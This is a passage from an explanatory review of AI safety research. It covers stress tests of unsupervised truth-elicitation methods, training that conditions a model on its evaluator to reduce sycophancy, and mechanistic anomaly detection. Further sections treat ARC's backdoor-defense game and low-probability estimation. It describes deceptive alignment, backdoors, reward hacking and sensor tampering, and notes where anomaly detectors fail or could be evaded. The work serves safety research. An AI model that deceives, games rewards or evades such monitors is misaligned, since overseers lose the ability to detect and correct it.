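**Questions without an answer.** The third test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated

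relative confidence = ½ Var(*G*) / Var(*X*)

where *G* is the scores for maths, *X* is an equal mixture of the scores for maths and politics, and Var is the variance, a measure of how widely scores spread. If the opinions all get the average maths score, the result is 1. If a method treats the two kinds of statement alike, it is 0.5. It is lower still if the method mainly separates maths from politics. For example, if each group has a variance of 1 but their averages are 4 apart, Var(*X*) is 5 and the relative confidence is 0.1.

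Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but none that lacked labels for the hard task reached a relative confidence of 0.6. CCS largely sorted statements by which dataset they came from. Bootstrapped prompting did well on maths but was just as confident on political questions. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a blog post on the same work, reports that the method marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Its answers were coherent, and a user who didn't know that the questions had no right answer would have noticed nothing wrong.

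### Combining the methods

Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better by using label-free training to find the features that stand out on the hard questions, then using easy labelled questions to identify which of them is truth. This resembles Burns's plan to list a few truth-like features and choose among them. They also hoped that if one probe found the wrong feature, a large collection of probes might include one that found the right feature.

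To combine probes without labels, they added them one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the existing group on most examples. Alternatively, they gave more weight to probes that did well on easy comparisons of numbers. The ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods to favour accuracy over political leaning on the PolitiFact statements. They did not do so on the news comments, and one of them was worse at judging maths in the mixed test. Cluster-Norm, the repair Laurito and colleagues had proposed, did not noticeably help with the professor's opinion either.

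The stress tests used bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute, in place of ICM, and they included no method that trains the whole model, such as weak-to-strong training. Those methods might do better, though the confidence term in weak-to-strong training resembles the label-free training that failed here. The team also acknowledged that mixing school maths with political opinions is unrealistic, and the mix probably made it easier for probes to separate the two.

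### Telling the model who is judging

Another approach accepts that a model learns to satisfy its evaluator and tries to make it satisfy a better one. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) put a description of the evaluator in each training prompt. After training, they replaced it with a description of a better evaluator than any in the training prompts. They presented the method as a response to ELK, hoping to draw on the model's knowledge of ideal evaluation.

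Harris and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant. Each training prompt stated the slant of the reply that followed, and the test prompts asked for an unbiased reply. An AI grader judged 64.8% of reply pairs to be even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training prompts left out the statements of slant and 49.4% when those statements were shuffled. But the original model scored 82.0% with the same request for an unbiased reply. The method therefore undid part of the harm from biased data and did not reveal a hard-to-reach ability. The grader also came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the training replies, so Harris and colleagues treated the figures as only a rough guide.

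The second experiment was about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1, while agreeing earned *s*, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 from one prompt to the next. The prompt gave *s* as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. The test used a level of 0%, which had never appeared in training.

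| Training | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the description, but in the other three it kept agreeing with the user, a difference the averages obscure.

The test was also closer to the training than it looks. Since *s* was below 1 in about half of the prompts, training often rewarded the model more for correcting the user than for agreeing. A model that saw the level could learn when honesty earned more reward and extend the pattern down to 0%. The comparison model did not see the level, and its two possible replies to a wrong answer earned the same reward on average, so training did not favor the honest one.

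In ELK, none of the training data comes from an evaluator who sees through every deception. Harris and colleagues acknowledged that a model might interpret the description of an ideal evaluator in terms of the real evaluators in its training data, and were unsure how serious this problem is. A model trained this way still learns to give the answers that the described evaluator would reward. If it takes "ideal evaluator" to mean a very careful person watching the SmartVault's cameras, it becomes a human simulator.

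## Mechanistic anomaly detection, from proposal to experiments

Probes, label-free training and evaluation-conditioned training are all meant to get a correct answer out of a model. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) has the more modest aim of detecting when a model produces a familiar output through an unfamiliar mechanism. Such a detector would raise an alarm when the usual reason for seeing a diamond on camera no longer applies, but it would not report where the diamond is.

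### The usual reason for a reassuring picture

In 2022, Christiano proposed explaining the predictor's reassuring forecasts in trusted cases, where people are sure the diamond is safe, and checking whether the same explanation covers each new forecast. Suppose the sensors are a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If a robber puts a picture in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the plate, the readings still agree, but for a different reason.

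MAD doesn't require picking out the feature for truth, the step at which the truth probes failed. A detector needs only trusted cases and some way to compare the processes behind two outputs, so no one has to judge the new case. But people learn less this way, because they can't tell from an alarm what happened.

Christiano suspected that a thief could not steal the diamond and leave intact the usual explanation for why it appears on camera. Suppose the thief replaces the diamond with a replica that is correct down to the position of every atom. A diamond normally looks the same from one moment to the next because small disturbances are too weak to rearrange its atoms. The swap is an enormous disturbance, and the atoms end up in the same arrangement only because somebody engineered the replica that way. If a thief kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, Christiano thought one could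 plausibly define that as not stealing it.

More generally, let *f(x)* be a number calculated from a model's output on input *x*, such as how clearly the forecast shows a safe diamond. On trusted data, *f(x)* varies around an average, E[*f*]. For a new input *x′*, the task is to work out how much of *f(x′)* − E[*f*] has the same causes as that variation.

An ordinary outlier detector flags *x′* if it is unlike the trusted inputs. MAD instead checks whether the model processes *x′* differently from them. Footage of a freshly painted vault would be unlike any trusted footage, but the diamond would still appear in it for the usual reason. An input can also look ordinary but cause unusual processing inside the network.

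Christiano hoped that MAD would also help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves some goal of its own, and misbehaves once that serves the goal better. Although the same parts of the network may be involved in both, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world during training and with its strategy later. If a detector flagged an input where this change occurred, people could shut the system down and retrain it on that input. This would not be enough if a single failure, or even a temporary shutdown, could be catastrophic.

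### Which reasons count as normal

A real network would probably forecast a safe diamond for many reasons, and tampering might be one of them even on the trusted data. Christiano suggested a cautious rule. People who prepare the trusted data carefully may be confident that bad reasons together account for at most a small fraction ε of the cases. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases could then be the complete set of good ones. For a new input, the detector finds whichever of these sets explains the forecast least well, and raises an alarm if that set fails to explain it.

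If three reasons account for 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of the trusted cases and ε is 1%, only the rarest is small enough to leave out. The detector then flags every input where that reason is responsible, whether it is a camera fault or something rare but harmless. In an extreme case, with a billion equally common reasons and an ε of one in a billion, the detector would flag every normal input. Christiano thought such false alarms were manageable, for example by making ε smaller.

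Good but unfamiliar plans are a more serious difficulty. In the trusted cases, the diamond may have been safe because nobody tried to steal it. An AI that stops a robber with a new defence keeps the diamond safe for a different reason, and the detector may flag this as readily as tampering. A reader on the AI Alignment Forum thought that, in important cases, we would typically want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

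Christiano's tentative solution relies on why the two sensors, the camera and the pressure plate, agree. After a successful defence, they agree because both depend on the diamond, as they do on a night when nobody tries to steal it. After a theft, they agree because the robber faked both. An explanation of the agreement based on the diamond therefore covers the new defence but not the theft. ARC set this idea aside until it understood explanations better, so there was no tested way to distinguish a new but successful defence from a theft with faked sensor readings.

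### Why backdoors make a good test

ARC had no definition of "explanation" in 2022, but experimenters could start without one. Christiano recommended MAD over ELK as a target for experiments because he thought the models of the time posed hard anomaly detection problems but no hard cases of ELK.

In the cleanest test, an experimenter gives a model a backdoor by training it to do its task on clean data but produce some other output when a hidden trigger is present. The model then has two mechanisms, and the experimenter knows which one produced each output. This works even in very small models. To make the test harder, the defender can commit to a detector before an attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. Christiano expected detecting triggered inputs to be far easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor without ever seeing such an input, which other researchers had organised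 a competition to do.

Christiano also wanted tests in which nobody had planted the second mechanism. For instance, a character in a story may get a factual question wrong because the language model generating the story lacks the answer, or because it represents the character as ignorant or dishonest. A detector given only cases of the first kind should flag cases of the second.

Another suggestion was a miniature SmartVault on a grid, with a robot, a robber, a diamond and some rocks that both the robot and the robber can push. The cameras show only colours, and a pressure plate measures only weight. ARC expected an ordinary reporter trained on labels to do well, since nothing in the grid makes a human simulator easier to learn than a direct translator. ARC thought the same problem would be harder to solve by anomaly detection, but that such a solution would be more likely to carry over to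 difficult cases.

### Jenner's list of projects

Erik Jenner and several collaborators took up the experimental side. Their 2024 post *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* defines a task by a network, a set of trusted inputs, and a set of untrusted inputs that mixes normal and anomalous ones. A detector may learn from the trusted inputs, and sometimes from the untrusted ones, but never from labels marking the anomalies.

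Several of their proposed projects extended existing work. They wanted methods that worked better on Redwood's measurement tampering data, and more tasks as hard as Redwood's test of whether a function is correct, as long as there was good reason to think the tasks could be solved. They wanted detectors that catch a backdoor the first time somebody triggers it, since a real takeover attempt might give only one chance to catch it. They also proposed testing how the difficulty of a detection task depends on factors such as how much normal untrusted inputs differ from trusted ones.

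Other projects would stress-test the detectors. Experimenters could fine-tune a model to evade a detector, or search for inputs that get past it. They could also use a detector in training, to see whether an AI stops tampering with its measurements or learns to tamper in ways the detector misses. Roger and colleagues had wanted this last test for their own methods.

Jenner and the others believed that standard machine learning could make steady progress, and that related fields such as backdoor defence would supply methods and perhaps researchers. They knew of very few people working on MAD experiments with catastrophic risks in mind. ARC was concentrating on theory, EleutherAI had run one experiment as part of a paper on another subject, and they themselves often worked on MAD only part-time. They also had doubts, because there was no agreed definition of a mechanistic anomaly and because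 tests for which the experimenter knows the right answers might all be poor substitutes for realistic cases.

Jenner had started writing software for such tests before publishing the list. The library, cupbearer, gives tasks and detectors a common format, so anyone with a new detector can run it on existing tasks. EleutherAI's *cupbearer*, a copy that the group adapted for its own work, says there are "currently not that many" ready-made tasks and detectors. Ecosyste.ms' *cupbearer* (2023), an entry in a software directory, dates the original to March 2023 and its last code change to January 2025. The original had 22 stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects that interest them, so it never gained a large following.

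### How the practical detectors work

Without a usable definition of an explanation, experimenters turned to statistics. The simplest approach records the model's activations on trusted inputs and measures how far the activations on a new input are from the usual ones. The standard measure is Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here *x* is the list of activations for the new input, μ is the average list for trusted inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to deviations that break the usual pattern.

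Suppose two activations each have average 0 and variance 1 on trusted inputs, with a covariance of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. A new input with the values 2 and 2 has d² ≈ 4.2, which is not very unusual, while one with the values 2 and −2 has d² = 80. Each value is 2 away from its average in both cases, but the second combination almost never occurs on trusted inputs.

This is still outlier detection, applied to the network's activations instead of its input. It detects that the activations are unusual but not whether they affected the answer. A change of topic could produce a large distance even if the model answers in the normal way.

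Attribution detectors come closer to Christiano's proposal, because they estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer. EleutherAI built them on attribution patching, a technique from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. One way to measure the effect of an attention head, a component that carries information from one word to another, is to replace its output with its average output and see how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" changes. Doing this for every head and every question would be slow, so attribution patching estimates the effect by multiplying the change in the head's output by the gradient, the rate at which the preference responds to small changes in that output. The detector then lists the estimated effects of all the heads and measures how unusual that list is.

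Another kind of detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. One simple score counts the features that are active on the new input but were never active on trusted data. Researchers hope that an unusual process would involve features the model does not normally use.

All of these detectors can evaluate one input at a time. EleutherAI also tried "offline" detectors, which examine a whole batch of untrusted inputs together. The most successful one rescales the activations so that trusted inputs vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the untrusted batch varies most. If many of the inputs are anomalous in the same way, they should stand out in that direction. Offline detectors are of little use when an anomaly must be caught the first time it appears.

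### Early success on quirky models

The quirky models were suited to testing anomaly detection because they answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. Mallen and colleagues gave a detector only easy questions that mentioned Alice, then measured how well it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. They applied Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of truth probes at every layer instead of to the activations.

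The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. It was close to 1 on nearly all the tasks where the models had learned to treat the two characters very differently. The best truth probe had done much worse on hard questions, so detecting an anomaly was apparently easier than finding out what was true.

The detector could have scored high just by registering which of the two names was in the prompt, since that was enough to get every case right. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* therefore replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. The detector learned from trusted prompts with four of the Alice-like names, and the test used names from both groups that had not appeared in those prompts.

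The original method did considerably worse on this version, although the group had expected a good probe to ignore names. EleutherAI then tried about twenty combinations of features and scoring rules on Mistral 7B, an open language model. The best detector that judged inputs one at a time was plain Mahalanobis distance on activations, with an average AUROC of 0.87. The best detector that judged inputs in batches reached 0.94.

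Attribution sometimes worked better than activations. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.57 on activations and 0.91 on estimated effects. But attribution did worse on average, and combining it with activations did not improve the results much. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the new mechanistic methods consistently beat the detectors that used only activations.

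### Failure on a second model

EleutherAI had held back another model, Llama 3.1 8B, for a final check of its methods. Its *MAD research update 2* reports that detectors still worked well on arithmetic but poorly on everything else. Sparse autoencoders did no better than Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations, and neither did normalizing flows, which are networks that convert a complicated distribution of activations into a simple one. The group called the results discouraging and gave MAD a lower priority, pending a substantially new idea.

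Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose published the fuller results in April 2025 in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. The table shows the best AUROC on six of their tasks among detectors that score each input separately and combine the scores from all layers.

| Task | Mistral | Llama | Did Llama learn the faulty rule? |
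|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Is the city's population above a given number? | 0.987 | 0.581 | Yes |
| Is the review positive? | 0.760 | 0.741 | Yes |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.952 | 0.583 | No |
| Does one sentence imply the other? | 0.957 | 0.558 | No |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 | No |

Llama's low scores in the last three rows are weak evidence about the detectors, because the model had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was nothing for a detector to find. Anomalies in the task about reviews were hard to detect in both models. The task about population is therefore the clearest evidence that detectors missed real anomalous behaviour in Llama. That task was flawed, because the correct answer was "yes" to all of the easy questions with Alice-like names and "no" to all of the hard ones. Detectors worked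 on Mistral despite the same flaw, so it can't fully explain their failure on Llama.

EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods wouldn't reliably detect. The experiments support that possibility but don't show how common it would be. Johnston and colleagues also asked whether detection is harder in more capable models, but they left the question open, and two models are too few to answer it.

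They also found that different detectors often gave similar scores. Across tasks and layers, the scores of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of another outlier measure on the same activations, 0.99 with those of the count of new sparse features, and only 0.60 with those of an attribution detector. Most detectors seem to have measured how far apart the activations for the two groups of names were. No detector did well where the squared distance between the groups' averages was less than a hundredth of the total variance.

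A high score also does not show that a detector responds to the faulty reasoning. On Mistral, the best batch detector scored 0.96 on questions where Alice and Bob would give different answers and 0.93 where they would give the same one. An ideal MAD detector would score high on both, because it should flag Bob's method even when it happens to give the right answer. A detector that responded only to the kind of name in the prompt would too, so the experiment does not distinguish the two.

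A detector built to recognise a particular kind of misbehaviour did worse still. Anthropic researchers had detected models with planted backdoors using simple probes trained on general examples of deception. Johnston and colleagues trained a similar probe on common misconceptions and correct statements, which they thought would be closer to Bob's mistakes. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.64. They also asked each question again after suggesting that the answer was "no", and measured how far the model's answer shifted. This method scored 0.51, about the same as guessing.

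### When anomalies are rare

A detector with a high AUROC may still be hard to use, because AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are. Suppose one input in 1,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of the anomalies while raising false alarms on 5% of normal inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 anomalies but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

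This would be an excellent detector by the standards of the experiments, with an AUROC of about 0.98 if the scores for normal and anomalous inputs both follow bell curves of the same width. Its false-alarm rate would still have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real while it caught 90% of the anomalies.

How much this matters depends on what people do with an alarm. Someone choosing training data might not mind discarding 5% of it, and Johnston and colleagues thought MAD could be useful where little is at stake. But if a person has to investigate each alarm, more than 98% of the alarms they investigate will be false.

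Mallen and colleagues also pointed out that it can be difficult to choose the score above which a detector raises an alarm, because the trusted examples may all be easy. Hard questions can produce unusual activations even when the model answers them honestly, so a threshold that works well on easy questions may flag far too many hard ones. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

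The quirky models also did not try to avoid detection. EleutherAI tried its detectors on images altered slightly to fool an image classifier. The detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.8 for an ordinary classifier, but the standard detector did no better than chance for a classifier trained to resist such images. The group did not test whether an attacker who knew about the detectors could evade them. Other researchers have used adversarial optimisation to evade detectors that read activations.

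### ARC's backdoor game

ARC approached the problem of a deliberate opponent through theory. In September 2024, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, described a game between an attacker and a defender. The players agree on a class of functions that answer 0 or 1 to every input, such as all decision trees up to some size. The game then has four steps:

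1. The attacker chooses an original function *f* from the class and decides how likely each input is.
2. Chance picks an input *t* to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *g* from the class. It must differ from *f* on *t*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *g* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to tell which.

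The defender can examine the whole function it receives. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it would pick two functions that differ on a single input. Either could equally well be the original, so the defender could only guess.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers, and it measures how many examples one needs to learn a function from the class. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

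The defender learns a new function from a limited random sample of the given function's outputs, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote on the given input. It raises an alarm if the vote differs from the given function's output. The method works because most samples miss the few inputs where *f* and *g* differ, so most of the learned functions resemble the original.

For example, if the VC dimension is 10 and ε is one in 100,000, the defender uses samples of about 20,000 inputs. At most a fifth of these samples contain any input on which the two functions differ, and a function learned from a clean sample is wrong on at most 0.05% of inputs. With enough votes, the defender loses no more than about 0.15% of games.

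### What a fast defender can and cannot do

Learning may take far too long, so Christiano and colleagues also considered defenders limited to a practical amount of computation. If such a defender can learn the functions in a class, it can also detect backdoors in them by the same voting method. But they proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no such defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all logic circuits of practical size.

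In the proof, the attacker starts with a circuit whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker flips the output for the trigger alone, then scrambles the circuit with indistinguishability obfuscation, the technique ARC had used against entries in its prize contest. An efficient defender would have to break the cryptography to tell the altered circuit from the original.

Decision trees show that a defender can sometimes do better than learning. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each path ends at a leaf that gives the answer. The defence counts the questions on the path. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and ε, the largest fraction of inputs on which the two trees may disagree, is 2⁻⁴⁰. On the trigger, the original tree reaches its answer after *a* questions and the backdoored tree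 after *b*. Every input that takes the same two paths gets the same two conflicting answers, and these inputs make up at least 2^−(*a* + *b*) of the total. This fraction can't exceed 2⁻⁴⁰, so *a* + *b* is at least 40, and at least one of the paths has 20 or more questions.

A random trigger rarely takes such a long path through the original tree. Each leaf that deep receives at most 2⁻²⁰ of the inputs, so 1,000 such leaves together receive less than 0.1%. The long path is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and the defender can flag any input that takes 20 questions or more. This needs no training examples and no more time than running the tree once. It is a small working example of what MAD is meant to do, since the alarm depends on how the function reaches its answer rather than on what the input looks like.

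In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC acknowledges that little of this carries over. The voting method works because the trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Training fresh models might also reproduce whatever made the first one deceptive. The impossibility result is instead too pessimistic, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a cryptographically scrambled circuit. ARC still took it as a warning, since people already understand little about how most trained networks work.

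ARC noted that a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily find the backdoor used in the impossibility proof. For a trained network, the closest equivalent to the key is a record of its training, which developers have but the victim of an outside attacker does not. ARC therefore suggested giving the defender access to the attacker's computation in later versions of the game. ARC also left open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, which cryptographic arguments suggest are hard to learn.

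### ARC's account in 2026

At the end of 2022, about a third of ARC's research went into turning explanations into anomaly detectors. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. The hope is still that someone who understands why a model does well in training could tell when it does well on a particular input for the wrong reasons. The researcher thinks a working method would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

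But the researcher writes that nobody has turned that hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. The researcher could not begin to explain how MAD would work, and had the impression that no one else at ARC could either. Many colleagues remain optimistic that MAD is possible. ARC has mostly postponed work on it while trying to understand why models do well.

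## ARC's attempt to estimate model behaviour without sampling

Besides anomaly detection, ARC had planned to use explanations to estimate how often a model would do something rare and dangerous. The usual method is to run the model on many inputs and count the failures. This works for a failure that happens once in a hundred inputs, but a test of a million inputs will probably miss one that happens once in a billion.

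Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, called this task low probability estimation. They argued that such rare behaviour matters because a system may process far more inputs in use than in training, and because those inputs may change in ways that make the behaviour more common. To catch a deceptively aligned model, developers could define a distribution wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to any input the model might receive in use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe over that distribution.

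### Outputs too rare to count

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. Each reads a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs the token it scores highest. They generated eight kinds of random input, such as scraps of Python code ending in a colon, or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters. For each kind of input and each model, they chose 256 tokens that the model outputs at rates between one in 100,000 inputs and one in a billion. They measured these rates with 2³² runs (about 4.3 billion) but allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536), so few that simply running the model and counting would usually not turn up a given token even once.

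Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model gives some output only when the last word is "zebra", which happens once in a million inputs. One can generate inputs that end in "zebra" half the time and count each occurrence of the output as 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002. Half the inputs produce the output, so a handful of runs gives the correct average of 0.000001. One version adjusts each position in the text separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, so it can also find combinations of words that together make the output more likely.

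The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. The better one splits each list of activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Combining the first part from any input with the second part from any other then turns 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

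Importance sampling performed best, followed by the method that recombines activations. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that adjusts each position separately worked best on the smaller models, and the one that uses a random walk worked best on the larger ones. The method that fits a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

Wu and Hilton still preferred to develop the losing approach, because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the rare output. They gave the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives that output a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Training a model on the inputs that importance sampling finds is also the same as adversarial training, which developers already use. A method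 that needs no such input might let them train against a failure even when nobody can find an input that causes it.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, questioned how the comparison had been scored. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, the loss was

loss = *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Some methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton fitted a correction to each method's estimates before scoring them. Fitting it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite at zero, and a new method that approaches the rare output through a series of less rare stages in activation space. Their method often did better than recombining activations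 when the loss penalised errors in both directions about equally. When it penalised underestimates much more, recombining could do better because it tends to overestimate.

All these experiments concern single tokens, which a developer could block. The dangers Wu and Hilton had in mind involve long outputs, plans and actions.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. ARC's new goal was to outperform sampling, and it had a plan for using the estimates. Developers would build a catastrophe detector, for instance from a group of AI systems that carefully investigate each output. They would search for inputs on which the model's outputs set off the detector, and train the model to set it off less often. Sampling is far too slow for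 this if catastrophes are rare.

Knowing a system's structure can greatly reduce the computation needed for the estimate. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the structure can measure each condition separately, with about three million samples in total.

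ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that understanding a computation always allows an estimate at least as good as sampling. Write M for a network and E[M] for its average output. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² × Var(M), so 10,000 runs correspond to ε = 0.01. According to the principle, every type of network has a mechanistic estimator G that takes the network's weights and an explanation π and satisfies

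(G − E[M])² ≤ ε² × Var(M)

in roughly the time that 1/ε² runs would take. The explanation must not be much longer than the list of weights.

As stated, this is too easy, because π could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, a randomly chosen context, and asks for the average output in that context. The estimator has to match sampling on average over contexts, and a short explanation cannot contain the answer for every context.

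ARC believes the principle because it thinks a difference too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits looks as if it should output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. The cause might be that parts of the circuit share inputs, in which case π can include that fact. Or it might be that only the first ten bits matter, and slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations give 1. Then π identifies those bits, and the estimator checks the 1,024 cases itself.

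### Numbers with an even number of prime factors

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. ARC's Michael Winer illustrates the rule in *A Mike's-Eye View* with the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. Let λ(*i*) be +1 if *i* has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. Let *S* be the average of λ over these numbers. The fraction with an even number of prime factors is then (1 + *S*)/2.

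Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and finds that 520 are even in this sense and 480 odd.

| | Sampling | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about unchecked numbers | They resemble the checked ones | Half are even, half odd |
| Estimate of *S* | 40 / 1,000 = 0.04 | 40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004 |
| Estimated count of even cases | About 558 million | 536,870,932 |

The mechanistic count is exactly 20 more than half of 2³⁰. The 1,000 checks correct the estimate only for the numbers checked, because the estimator assumes that one value of λ carries no information about another. If that assumption is right, the true *S* should be around 1/√(2³⁰) ≈ 0.00003, so the mechanistic estimate is off by about that much. The typical error from 1,000 samples is a thousand times larger, about 0.03.

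The estimate could also have been very wrong. If λ were always +1, sampling would reveal it at once, but the mechanistic estimator would keep returning almost zero until somebody supplied an explanation. Mathematicians have proved that λ averages out to zero in the long run. According to Winer, the independence assumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Strictly, the hypothesis implies only that the sum of the values is about as small as a sum of coin tosses would be, but that is enough for this estimate.

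### Passing statistics through a network

ARC's best results so far are for randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's inputs are independent draws from a bell curve, and the task is to estimate each output's average over those inputs for one particular set of weights.

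*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) used cumulant propagation, a method ARC had introduced in 2022. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked with Hilton in 2024.) The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs, which are statistics such as averages and covariances, and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without ever running the network on an input.

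For example, suppose the sum entering a neuron follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. After the ReLU, its average is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and its variance is about 0.341. A neuron in the next layer takes this output, subtracts the output of a second, independent neuron of the same kind, and applies ReLU again. The difference has average 0 and variance 0.682. Treating it as a bell curve gives an average after the ReLU of 0.399 × √0.682 ≈ 0.329, but the true average is 0.282. The estimate is wrong because both neurons output zero a quarter of the time, which makes the difference exactly zero much more often than it would be under a bell curve.

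This error is smaller when the method sums over hundreds of neurons, because such a sum is much closer to a bell curve than a difference between two. The method can also reduce the error by tracking higher cumulants, which measure how a distribution departs from a bell curve. If it tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network *n* neurons wide, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ. This required two changes to the basic method, one of them special treatment for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. Without these changes, making the network wider did not reduce the error.

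Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version of their method needs about *n* times less computation than sampling. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4.

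The method did especially well on rare events. The team changed the last step of a network so that it output 1 when a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output the probability of exceeding 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method estimated the probability of events a hundred times rarer than one in 5,695 with a typical error under 30%. For events that rare, sampling with the same computation is less accurate than always guessing a probability of zero.

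These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC did little to optimise the code, as it acknowledges in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. ARC also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### A second contest

ARC opened a contest with a $100,000 prize pool in May 2026 to improve the method on deeper networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* said that the existing methods "break down as the depth grows". Entrants submitted programs instead of written proposals, as they had in 2022. AIcrowd, the company running the contest with ARC, scored the programs automatically on unseen random networks. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, and ARC encouraged them to use language models.

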